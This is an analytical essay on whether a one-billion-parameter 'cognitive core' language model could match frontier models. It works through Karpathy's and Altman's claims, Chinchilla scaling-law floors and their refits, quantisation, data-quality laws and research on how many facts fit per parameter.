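# Can a one-billion-parameter model match frontier language models? The evidence from scaling laws, experiments and historical trends

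## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Large language models are neural networks that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Engineers measure their size in parameters (or weights), the numbers that training adjusts. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, probably have hundreds of billions to trillions of parameters, though most of their developers don't publish the figures. Andrej Karpathy coined the term "cognitive core" for a proposed alternative, a model of perhaps one billion parameters that keeps the ability to solve problems, drops most of the facts that larger models memorise, and looks things up when it needs them. Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), moved in May 2026 to the Anthropic team responsible for the training runs behind its Claude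 models.

The claim about size comes from an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked how many bits the optimal core of intelligence would need. Karpathy answered that he could imagine cores that are "very good at even a billion parameters". He thought that in 20 years a person could have a very productive conversation with such a model. It might have to look up facts, but it would detect the gap in its knowledge and "do all the reasonable things". He did not say that it would match the frontier models of 2045, or even those of 2025.

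His reason is the poor quality of pre-training data. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous sample of the web. Karpathy thinks this gives the network two unrelated things, knowledge and general procedures, such as the ability to continue a pattern it has only just seen. He calls a random document from a frontier lab's collection "total garbage", stock tickers and slop, and says very little of the collection resembles a newspaper article. In his view, only a very large network can compress all that, and most of the compression is "memory work instead of cognitive work". If existing models could refine the collection until mostly the cognitive part remained, he thinks a much smaller network could learn from it. He adds that the small network would probably learn by distillation, which means training on the outputs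 of a larger and better model.

Karpathy already held a version of this view in July 2024. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison copied to his blog, he wrote that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. He argued that models have to get larger before they can get smaller, because it takes a capable model to separate the two. Each generation would help write the training data for the next, until the result was a "perfect training set". He predicted that GPT-2 trained on that set would be a strong model by 2024 standards, though it might lack some knowledge of chemistry. The largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters, so this is nearly the same claim with nearly the same number. In another post, from mid-2025, he gave the core "a few billion" parameters. Nobody has derived the one-billion figure. When Patel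 pressed him on it, Karpathy said that it should take "at least a billion knobs to do something interesting".

He also makes a separate and more contestable claim, that memory harms language models. He told Patel that people are bad at memorising and so have to find general patterns, whereas a language model can recite a random string after one or two passes over it. While he was writing nanochat, a small codebase for building a chatbot, he replaced a standard routine for synchronising several processors with his own, and coding assistants kept trying to put the standard one back. This fits his explanation, but the assistants may instead have made poor use of the code in front of them, and a model with less memory but the same weakness might have done no better.

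Patel objected that a billion is too many. He pointed to gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's model of about 20 billion parameters, released in August 2025. He judged it far better than the original GPT-4 of March 2023, which he put at more than a trillion parameters (OpenAI has never published the number). Given that trend, he expected the core to need only tens of millions of parameters, or even millions, in 10 years. Karpathy had said 20 years, but he didn't correct Patel. He replied that he already felt contrarian at a billion and that "maybe" the core could get a little smaller. His one practical argument for a minimum size was that a model which looks up everything cannot think in its head, so some basic curriculum has to stay in the weights.

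Patel's trend from one trillion parameters to 20 billion is a fifty-fold fall in about 2.4 years. At that rate, a one-billion-parameter model would reach the same level by the middle of 2027, which makes Karpathy's 20 years look very cautious. But 10 years at the same rate, starting from 20 billion, would leave a model with fewer than 2,000 parameters, which is absurd. The decline must slow at some point, and these two figures aren't enough to predict when.

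Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a similar target a few months earlier, at a conference that the data company Snowflake (2025) scheduled for early June. Constellation Research's *OpenAI's enterprise business surging, says Altman* quotes his ideal as "a very tiny model that has superhuman reasoning capabilities", with access to every imaginable tool and a trillion tokens of context. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that models read and write; the context is the text a model has in view at once.) He said it would then not matter whether the model itself held the knowledge, and he called using models as databases "sort of ridiculous". He gave no size for "tiny" and said that OpenAI was not about to ship such a model.

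"Tiny" here can only describe the weights. A model also needs working memory for its context, which Patel estimates at 320 kilobytes per token for the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. At that rate, a trillion tokens would fill 320 petabytes. A smaller model needs less memory per token, but even at a tenth of the rate, a trillion tokens would fill 32 petabytes.

### How a model learns, and what a score measures

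During pre-training the network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights so that the token which really did come next would have received a higher probability. The loss measures how badly the predictions went. If the network gave the true next token a probability $p_i$ at position $i$, then over $N$ tokens the loss in bits is

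$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p_i$$

A token to which the model gave a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, and a token to which it gave one eighth has a loss of 3 bits, so the average loss over the two is 2 bits. A lower average means better predictions. It cannot be zero, because no reader could predict every word of a text from the words before it.

Loss is a crude signal. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke gives the example of the training sentence "one plus one is five". A network that expected the numeral "5" gets the same penalty as one that expected "sausage", because only the probability of the exact token counts. Loss also averages different kinds of failure together, which limits its use for testing a claim that treats memory and thinking as separable. A network can do badly on a token because it never stored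 somebody's birthplace or because it failed to follow an argument to its conclusion, and the average does not distinguish between the two.

Post-training, the next stage, teaches the pre-trained network to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools such as a search engine. In a year-end review that Willison (2025) excerpts, Karpathy describes reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the stage that labs added in 2025. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, mostly mathematics and code, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Models trained this way began to break problems into intermediate steps and revisit those steps. Tasks of this kind (verifiable tasks) provide a training signal that is reliable and easy to obtain. Long, open-ended work, such as running a research project or maintaining a large piece of software for months, mostly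 provides no such signal, so progress on verifiable tasks need not carry over to it.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Researchers have long used one called MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that, in Goedecke's summary, mixes SAT-style language, mathematics and general knowledge. Karpathy expected that a small model trained on perfect data would score "a bit lower" on MMLU because it would lack some chemistry knowledge, but the score alone can't show whether the model lost points for lack of that knowledge or for poor reasoning. Scores can also be inflated by contamination, which occurs when test questions or close copies of them get into the training data, because a model can then recite answers that it appears to work out. And once two models both score close to 100%, the test can no longer show which is better.

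### What counts as a billion parameters

A model's parameters can be counted in more than one way. Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, in which the network contains many parallel blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. Such a model has a total parameter count, which determines how much memory it fills, and a much smaller active count, which determines how much computation each token requires. Patel's own example, gpt-oss-20b, holds about 21 billion weights and uses about 3.6 billion for any one token, so it is already most of the way down to one billion if only active parameters are counted. The total is the fairer count for Karpathy's claim, because he proposes removing stored material, and weights that are inactive for one token can still store facts and skills that other tokens need.

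The embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every token in the model's vocabulary, takes up a much larger share of a small model than of a huge one. With a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens and 1,200 numbers for each, the table has 300 million parameters, or 30% of a one-billion-parameter model. A design that uses a second table for the output needs another 300 million. Some researchers leave embeddings out of the count, so two models that are both called "1B" can differ considerably in how many parameters the rest of the network has.

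The last complication is precision. Patel asked for a number of bits and Karpathy answered with a number of parameters, but each parameter, or weight, can be stored in more or fewer bits. The memory in bytes is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. At the usual 16 bits, one billion weights take 2 GB. Willison gives the same calculation for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which takes 140 GB. Engineers can also round the weights so that they take fewer bits, which is called quantisation. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes a model quantised close to the limit. Bonsai 27B is a compressed form of Qwen3.6 27B, which has 27 billion parameters. In the smaller of its two versions, every weight is either −1 or +1, and scaling factors shared by groups of weights bring the average to 1.125 bits per weight. The larger version also allows weights of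 zero.

| Model | Bits per weight | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|
| One billion parameters | 16 | 2 GB |
| One billion parameters | 4 | 0.5 GB |
| One billion parameters | 1.125 | 0.14 GB |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 16 | 54 GB |
| Bonsai 27B, ternary | 1.71 | 5.9 GB |
| Bonsai 27B, 1-bit | 1.125 | 3.9 GB |

So a model with 27 times as many parameters as Karpathy's core fits in about twice the memory that the core would need at ordinary precision. It also fits on a phone, since PrismML estimates that an iPhone with 12 GB of memory has about 6 GB available for a model and its working data. If the aim is a capable model on a small device, the parameter count may be the wrong thing to minimise.

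Compression lowers the model's scores, and PrismML's summary makes the loss look smaller than it is. The 1-bit version averages 76.1 over 15 benchmarks against 85.0 for the original, which the company describes as keeping 90%. But the shortfall from a perfect score rises from 15.0 to 23.9 points, or about 60%. The company calls mathematics "nearly untouched", at 91.7 against 95.3, but the shortfall there rises by about three quarters because the original made so few errors. Tool calling falls from 80.0 to 66.0, which matters most for a cognitive core because it depends on tools for every fact it has dropped.

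Counting bits also shows how little of its training text a small model could retain. Patel calculates that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, has about 0.07 bits of weights per training token. A one-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, trained on the same text, would have about 0.001 bits per token. Such a model could learn only what recurs across a great many documents, which Karpathy would say is the goal.

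### Three readings of the claim

Karpathy's claim was about the 2040s, so a weak one-billion-parameter model in 2026 does not refute it. Current evidence can still show whether the gap to larger models closes as training improves, or whether some limit remains however good the training gets. Whether the gap has closed depends on what the small model has to match.

The most demanding reading is that a one-billion-parameter model could equal today's frontier models at everything. To confirm it, the small model would have to match them on factual questions without any lookup, on new problems with checkable answers, and on long projects that people have to judge. A single gap that better training fails to close would refute it. Factual recall is the obvious place to look for one, because obscure facts can't be derived from one another and each takes up some of the model's capacity. Parity would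 be harder still if the small model had to match the frontier of its own time rather than that of 2026. Better data would also help a trillion-parameter model, so parity would require that the extra parameters had stopped being useful. Neither Karpathy nor Altman claims this much, since both expect the small model to know less.

Their claim is closer to a second reading, that the small model could match the frontier's reasoning while looking up its facts. One test is to give both models the same search tool and a set of problems that neither has seen. A cleaner test puts every document a problem requires into both models' contexts, so that missing facts cannot explain a failure. If the small model still cannot combine the information it has been given, it lacks reasoning ability, and if that persists as training improves, the second reading is wrong. Confirming this reading takes more than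 success at mathematics, because a model that relies on lookup must also notice what it is missing, work out what to search for, and follow a plan over many steps. The amount of computation each model is allowed matters too. If a small model gets a thousand attempts and a large one gets a single attempt, equal scores mean that this much extra computation can make up for the difference in size. Some informed people already expect this reading to fail. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks that knowledge is integral to thinking and that one billion parameters is not enough.

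The third reading is that a one-billion-parameter model could match an earlier frontier model, such as the original GPT-4. This is the version that Patel's comparison with gpt-oss-20b supports, and it is the easiest to check because GPT-4's abilities in March 2023 are fixed. It would be confirmed if the small model performed equally well on a broad range of tests, including some written after its training data was complete, to rule out contamination. Factual recall should be scored separately here too, because a small model could beat GPT-4 at competition mathematics and still do much worse on recall. It would count against this reading if one-billion-parameter models levelled off below GPT-4 even as their data improved and their training lengthened. A plateau in reasoning would also rule out the other two readings, assuming that today's frontier models reason at least as well as GPT-4 did.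 Matching GPT-4 would be much weaker evidence for those readings, since the frontier has advanced a long way since 2023.

If a small model's loss stays above a large model's no matter how much data the small model is trained on, that is strong evidence against parity at everything. It is weaker evidence against parity in reasoning. A cognitive core should predict ordinary web text worse than a large model does, because much of that text consists of facts the core has dropped. The gap in loss is evidence against parity in reasoning only to the extent that it comes from tokens that take reasoning to predict.

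## What scaling laws predict for a model held at one billion parameters

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to its number of parameters and its amount of training text, with constants chosen to match the results of many training runs. It gives a way to estimate how far more text alone could take a small model. The most widely used one comes from a DeepMind team, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, and carries the name of Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that they trained to test it:

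$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other five symbols are constants. $E$ is the loss of an ideal predictor. The size term, $A/N^{\alpha}$, is the extra loss of the best network with only $N$ parameters. The data term, $B/D^{\beta}$, is the further loss from training on a limited amount of text. With $\alpha$ near 0.35, increasing the number of parameters tenfold divides the size term by about 2.2. These losses use natural logarithms, so they are measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

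To find the constants, the team trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted the formula to the final losses, using a measure of error that limits the influence of outlier runs. The published values were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $\alpha = 0.34$, $B = 410.7$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

The law was mainly meant to help divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text. Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so increasing one means reducing the other. Two of the team's three methods put the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter, but the third, the fitted formula, implied about 70. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the mismatch to the fitting. They recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in one of the original charts and refitted the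 formula. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop too early, as the team later confirmed. Hoffmann's team had also rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which by itself inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The corrected constants are $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $\alpha = 0.3478$, $B = 2085.43$ and $\beta = 0.3658$, and they imply about 20 tokens per parameter, matching the other two methods.

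### One billion parameters and unlimited text

If $N$ stays at one billion while $D$ grows without limit, the data term approaches zero and the size term remains, so the loss can never fall below $E + A/N^{\alpha}$. With the original constants, $N^{\alpha}$ is $10^{9 \times 0.34}$, or about 1,148. The size term is therefore 406.4/1,148 = 0.354, and the lower bound on the loss is 1.69 + 0.354 = 2.044.

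To see what that floor is worth, one can look for a model of size $M$, trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that has the same loss. $E$ appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{A}{M^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(20M)^{\beta}} = \frac{A}{(10^{9})^{\alpha}}$$

Trial and error gives $M \approx 21$ billion, where the left side is 0.1257 + 0.2286, or about 0.354. With the corrected constants, $N^{\alpha}$ is about 1,350, the size term is 0.357 and the floor is 2.174. The matching model then has about 6.9 billion parameters, since 0.182 + 0.175 = 0.357. So a one-billion-parameter model trained on unlimited text of this kind would only match a seven-billion-parameter model trained on about 140 billion tokens.

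The two answers differ by a factor of three because of the data term; the size term hardly changes. Under the original constants, limited text hurts an ordinary model a lot, so unlimited text gives the small model a bigger advantage.

The figure of seven follows from $\alpha$ and $\beta$ being nearly equal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that this near equality also keeps the best ratio of tokens to parameters nearly constant. When the two exponents are equal, the size and data terms of an optimally trained model are equal too. Unlimited text removes the data term. To match a model trained that way, an optimally trained model with limited text has to halve both terms, which takes about $2^{1/0.35} \approx 7$ times the parameters. The same factor should apply at any size, so a model of 10 billion parameters with unlimited text would match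 an optimally trained model of roughly 70 billion.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives almost the same answer from a separate fit to C4, a filtered collection of web pages. The result depends more on whether the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues includes five runs that trained models on very little text for their size. Their main fit leaves those runs out.

| Constants | Size term at 1 billion | Floor | Model with the same loss at 20 tokens per parameter |
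|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.354 | 2.04 | 21 billion |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.360 | 2.05 | 15.6 billion |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.357 | 2.17 | 6.9 billion |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, with the five runs | 0.364 | 2.25 | 4.3 billion |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.349 | 2.22 | 7.1 billion |

Chinchilla, released in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula puts its loss at 1.974, which is 0.20 below the small model's floor. Chinchilla therefore gives the true next token about 1.22 times as much probability, on a geometric average, as the small model would at its floor. More of the same text can't close that gap. The smallest model that could ever reach Chinchilla's loss has about 10.7 billion parameters (2.9 billion under the original constants). Even an infinitely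 large model with unlimited text would be only 0.357 below the small model's floor, because its loss would still include $E$.

### How much weight the floor can bear

The formula's prediction for unlimited text is an extrapolation. The longest training runs used to fit it had 500 billion tokens, and developers now train small models on many times that. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula becomes less accurate as the gap in computing power grows between the runs used to fit it and the runs it predicts.

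Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that its errors are largest where model size and data are most out of balance, which is exactly the case here. The Chinchilla formula adds its terms, so a given amount of extra text is worth the same to a small model as to a large one. In the training runs that the Meta team examined, larger models gained more from it. They therefore raised the sum to a power:

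$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k}$$

Setting $k = 1$ in the new formula gives the Chinchilla formula, but the best fits had $k$ between 0.31 and 0.45. On runs longer than any used in the fitting, the new formula cut the average error from 1.98% to 0.88% on Farseer, another group's set of 404 runs, and from 1.44% to 0.58% on Meta's own runs. At a loss of 2.17, an error of 2% is about 0.04, which is enough to change the answer from seven billion to five or ten billion.

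The new formula still has a floor, $(A/N^{\alpha})^{k} + E$. With the published constants, a one-billion-parameter model at its floor matches an ordinary model of about 4 billion parameters on Meta's runs and about 13 billion on Farseer's. The additive formula gives 9 billion and 90 billion. The published constants are heavily rounded, so all four figures are rough, but in both cases the more accurate formula is less favourable to the small model. The correction matters less for Hoffmann's measurements, where $k$ is closer to 1, so the estimate of 7 billion probably still holds there.

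Videau and colleagues also warn that none of their runs got near the point where loss stops falling. On Farseer's data, changing the formula lowers their estimate of $E$ from 0.45 to 0.03 but only slightly changes how well it fits. This uncertainty doesn't affect the matching calculation, since $E$ cancels, but it means nobody knows how much further the largest models' loss can fall.

A one-billion-parameter network must have some best achievable loss on a given kind of text, but the fitted floor describes only what one architecture and one training method achieved on one mixture of data. In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained 152 configurations of up to 50 million parameters and found that, even at a fixed size, loss varied with the balance between depth and width. Hoffmann's team also expected methods to improve, and urged later researchers to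 find ones with larger scaling exponents.

A more serious problem for this question is that loss is an average over web text. Suppose one token in 20 depends on an obscure fact, and the larger model gives each of these tokens 55 times as much probability as the small model does. That difference of 4 nats on 5% of the text would account for the whole gap of 0.20 without any difference in reasoning. The average can also hide a large gap in reasoning. If only one token in 200 takes real reasoning to predict, a small model could be 4 nats worse on each of those tokens and its average loss would rise by just 0.02.

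In practice, loss is also an imprecise guide to skill. Chinchilla and an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, used the same amount of computation, but Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. By the corrected formula, their losses differ by about 0.026, yet Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the MMLU exam against Gopher's 60.0%. A gap of 0.20 is nearly eight times as large, so it would be unwise to dismiss it as trivia. But Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on MMLU's college mathematics and formal logic, and on tests of mathematical induction and logical arguments from another collection. These are only four tasks out of more than a hundred, so the results may be due to chance, but they are the sort of task that a cognitive core should be good at.

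*LLMs on the Line* (2025) examined how a model's loss on one collection of text relates to its loss on another, and found that the choice of pre-training data had the biggest effect on this relationship. Two models with equal loss on web pages can therefore have different losses on other material if they were trained on different text. A cognitive core could thus reason well even if its loss on web text stays above the floor.

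### The limits of overtraining

Training a model on far more tokens than the best ratio is called overtraining, and developers do it on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only when the aim is the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. A developer who expects to run a model billions of times may prefer to pay more for training and get a smaller one. The corrected Chinchilla constants show how quickly the bargain deteriorates for a model of one billion parameters:

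| Training tokens | Loss | Ordinary model with the same loss | Training computation, relative to that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 2.530 | 1 billion | 1 times |
| 1 trillion | 2.259 | 3.8 billion | 3.4 times |
| 10 trillion | 2.211 | 5.3 billion | 18 times |
| 100 trillion | 2.190 | 6.1 billion | about 130 times |
| No limit | 2.174 | 6.9 billion | No limit |

Increasing the training text from 20 billion tokens to one trillion lowers the predicted loss by 0.27. Any amount of further text lowers it by at most another 0.085. One or two trillion tokens therefore take a model of this size most of the way to its lowest possible loss, so by this estimate a shortage of text isn't what limits it.

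The formula assumes that every token is new, but the supply of good text is limited. Even to train Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, Hoffmann's team went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. Karpathy's plan would worsen the shortage unless models write enough new text to replace what the plan discards. Later researchers have extended the formula to repeated text by counting "effective" tokens instead of actual ones. Fang (2025) found in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* that deliberately repeating some documents more than others can produce a better dataset with the same number of tokens.

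New text can also help less than expected if it resembles what the model has already read. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues analysed over 400 models and found cases where improvement slowed more than the usual laws predict. They linked this to high data density, which roughly means many similar documents, and to a poor balance between model size and the amount of data.

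More training may even make a model worse. The Chinchilla formula can't represent this, because its loss always falls as $D$ rises. But *LLMs as Noisy Channels*, an ICML conference paper, describes experiments in which models got worse when researchers compressed them, fine-tuned them (trained them further for a particular purpose) or trained them for too long. It treats a model as a radio channel, with model size as the bandwidth, training data as the signal and imperfections in training as the noise. Its formula, based on Shannon's 1948 theorem about how much information such a channel can carry, allows performance to improve and then decline as noise begins to dominate. Fitted to small models and short runs, the formula correctly predicted the behaviour of a model nearly twice as large trained on twice as many tokens. This modest extrapolation doesn't establish where the decline would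 begin for a one-billion-parameter model. The possibility still matters for a cognitive core, which would need post-training after its long pre-training and might then have to be compressed to fit on a phone.

### Laws with a term for data quality

All of this holds the quality of the text constant, whereas Karpathy's argument is that better text would let a small model do more. Several recent laws include quality, and they differ on whether it can lower the floor. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add a variable $Q$, which is 1 for clean text and falls towards 0 as the text gets worse:

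$$L(N,D,Q) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}Q^{\gamma}}$$

$Q$ appears only in the data term, so better text has the same effect as more text. As $D$ grows without limit, that term vanishes whatever the value of $Q$. If this law is right, a perfect training set would get a one-billion-parameter model to its floor sooner but would not lower that floor.

To test the law on next-token prediction, they took ordinary web text and replaced half the tokens in some samples with random ones. They varied the share of corrupted samples from none to 50% and trained on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens, with three repeats of each combination. The fitted $\gamma$ and $\beta$ were both about 0.40, so a dataset with half its samples corrupted was about as useful as a clean dataset half the size. The extra loss from the noise also shrank with more data as the formula requires, and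 there was no sign that the remaining terms depended on $Q$.

This is weak evidence against Karpathy, though. The test used only one small model, so it couldn't measure how the effect of data quality depends on model size. Random tokens also differ from the bad data Karpathy complains about. A network can't learn to predict them, so it gains nothing by using parameters on them. His complaint is about stock tickers and other text with real patterns, which a network can learn at the expense of something more useful.

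*Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data* (Chang, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2024) uses real variation in text and more than 200 models with 25 million to 1.5 billion parameters. It replaces $D$ with a count of effective training tokens, which depends on how diverse the text is and how synthetic it is, as measured by another model. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with actual accuracy on eight reasoning tasks. But in this law too, quality acts only through the amount of data, so by construction better text cannot lower the floor.

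In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) prepared 23 versions of a web collection by filtering it, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite it. They then trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters and fitted all five constants separately for each version. Every constant changed, including $A$ and $\alpha$, so the floor for a one-billion-parameter model can change with the data.

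Their constants can be used to estimate how far the floor falls. For plain web text they report $A = 3{,}367$, $\alpha = 0.38$ and $E = 1.42$, which puts the floor for one billion parameters at about 2.70. For a mixture of one third web text and two thirds text rewritten as questions and answers, they report $A = 14{,}201$, $\alpha = 0.48$ and $E = 1.53$. The larger exponent divides the size term by about eight, the larger coefficient multiplies it by about four, and the floor falls to about 2.21. The plain-text constants give roughly the same loss for a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. But the mixture also helps that larger model, which would reach about 1.96, well below the small model's new floor.

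These floors are extrapolated far beyond the data, since no run used more than 200 billion tokens. For some of the filtered collections, the same calculation gives floors from 0.9 to 5.0, a range far too wide to reflect a real property of the text. Ardalani and colleagues also found that the ranking of datasets changes with scale, and that a treatment that improves one constant often worsens another. Their results are good evidence that text quality affects how much a small model can learn, but they can't establish the size of the effect at one billion parameters.

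## How many facts fit in a billion parameters

Researchers can measure knowledge separately from reasoning by inventing facts, so that a network can't have learned them already or work them out. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote a program that makes up people, each with a name and six attributes (birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city). The program picks the values at random and inserts them into sentence templates, with many wordings for each attribute. They then trained versions of GPT-2 from scratch on the biographies of up to 20 million people.

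Because the values are random, we can calculate how much information a biography contains. A choice among $n$ equally likely options takes $\log_2 n$ bits to record. There are 67,200 possible birth dates (12 months, 28 days, 200 years), so a date takes 16.0 bits. The birth city takes 7.6 bits, the university 8.2, the major 6.6 and the employer 8.0. The working city takes none, because it is always the city of the employer's headquarters. The pronoun and a record of which names are in use add a few more bits, for a total of about 50 bits per person.

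Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the minimum number of bits a model must store to reach its measured accuracy, then divided this by its number of parameters. The result was about 2 bits per parameter for networks of many sizes and shapes, once each fact had appeared about 1,000 times in training. Fine-tuned models can use these facts as well as recite them, for example to answer questions about a person's birthday or compare two birthdays. At 2 bits per parameter, a one-billion-parameter model could hold the records of about 40 million people.

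In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on sequences of 64 random tokens instead of text. The tokens came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each carries 11 bits and each sequence 704. A model that has memorised a sequence gives its tokens high probabilities, and a compression program can use those probabilities to store the sequence in fewer than 704 bits. The amount memorised is the total number of bits saved across the dataset. As the dataset grows, this total rises and then levels off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8. The figure is a lower bound, because training may not find the best possible weights. It also comes from networks of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, so a billion parameters is fifty times the largest size tested.

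The two results give a range for a model of one billion parameters:

$$\frac{10^9 \times 2}{8} = 250 \text{ MB} \qquad\qquad \frac{10^9 \times 3.6}{8} = 450 \text{ MB}$$

At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 2 GB, so the facts amount to between an eighth and a quarter of its size. The two results may differ because Allen-Zhu and Li's networks had to model varied English sentences as well as the facts, but the two teams also estimated the stored bits in different ways.

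Both teams trained their networks almost entirely to memorise. A usable model must also handle grammar and arithmetic and follow instructions, and a cognitive core would use most of its parameters for these abilities. For an ordinary one-billion-parameter model, 250 to 450 MB is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate.

Morris and colleagues also trained on real web text, which has patterns to learn as well as passages to memorise. The models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full, and only then began to do better on text they had not seen, possibly because a full network has to share information between passages to save space. This fits Karpathy's idea that a poor memory pushes a learner towards general patterns. But it doesn't give small models an obvious advantage, because frontier models are also well past the point where their capacity fills. At two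 to three bits per token, 15 trillion tokens contain 30 to 45 trillion bits, about ten times what even a trillion parameters could hold.

### Training conditions that lower the figure

Two bits per parameter is what Allen-Zhu and Li measured under good conditions. They also tried worse ones:

| Condition | Bits per parameter | One billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures to each fact | 2 | 250 MB |
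| The same, weights rounded to 8 bits | 2 | 250 MB |
| The same, weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 88 MB |
| The same, mixture of 32 experts | about 1.5 | about 190 MB |
| 100 exposures to each fact | 1 | 125 MB |
| 100 exposures, seven tokens in eight are junk | about 0.05 | about 6 MB |
| The same, with the useful text labelled | about 0.5 | about 60 MB |

The number of exposures matters most for rare facts. Allen-Zhu and Li think a single pass through a large web crawl might mention the capital of the United States a million times. The founding year of a provincial museum might come up only a handful of times, far fewer than even the 100 exposures in the table.

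The junk result bears on Karpathy's complaint about training data. When seven out of eight tokens were useless, the network stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without them, so clean data can make a very large difference to what a small model knows. But the reduction was only a factor of about 1.3 when the useful facts appeared 1,000 times. Labelling the data also helped. With a special token in front of each useful passage, much as a web address might identify a Wikipedia article, the reduction was twofold instead of 20-fold, because the network learned by itself which source was worth remembering. A developer could therefore get part of the benefit of a perfect training set by labelling an imperfect one. These experiments didn't test whether junk also harms reasoning, which Karpathy cares about more.

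A model on a phone would probably have rounded parameters. Rounding them to 8 bits causes no measurable loss of facts, but at 4 bits the model keeps only about a third. Allen-Zhu and Li tried only one rounding method, so others may lose less at 4 bits.

### How much of Wikidata would fit

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, used real facts from a commercial table of 10 million companies, with fields such as the founding date and the legal representative, and from Wikidata, a free database that stores facts as triples (a subject, a property and a value). They trained models of 20 million to 500 million parameters and counted how many facts each could hold with at least 95% accuracy. Capacity rose linearly with the number of parameters, not counting the embedding table. For the company data, a line fitted to the small models correctly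 predicted the capacity of one eight times larger. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020) had already found a roughly linear relationship at 80% accuracy, with one million facts in a model of 55 million parameters and seven million in one of 160 million.

Wikidata has about 15 billion triples. Lu and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise them all. At that ratio, a one-billion-parameter model could hold about 15 million triples, or 0.1% of the total.

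Fewer than 1,000 billion parameters could be enough with more training, because 100 passes don't fill a model. In the company experiments, capacity kept rising until about 1,000 passes. If the average triple takes 10 bits (a guess), the laboratory rates imply 42 to 75 billion parameters for the whole of Wikidata, which is still far more than one billion. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a one-billion-parameter model has 0.24 bits for each triple. Even if it used all 16 bits of every weight to store facts, it would have about one bit per triple, enough to record the answer to a single yes-or-no question about each.

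Lu and colleagues also found that models waste some of this space. They trained a 41-million-parameter model to name a company's legal representative and to name the company given the representative, and it seemed to store the two directions as separate facts. It also seemed to store facts that it could have derived, such as the difference between two companies' longitudes. Closely related attributes of one company, such as its type and its type code, did share space. Facts learned later tended to overwrite earlier ones, which is another reason why models forget facts that seldom come up in training.

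### A challenge to the linear rule

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that all these studies trained and tuned their models too little. For each of 11 sets of random facts, ranging from 45 to 49,920 facts, they searched for the narrowest one-layer network that could memorise the whole set without error. They tuned the training settings automatically and allowed up to 40,000 passes. The required width, $d$, grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, $N$. The network's main layers have about $12d^2$ parameters, so their size grows very slowly, as $(\log N)^2$. If a model's total size followed the same rule, one billion parameters would be more than enough for Wikidata.

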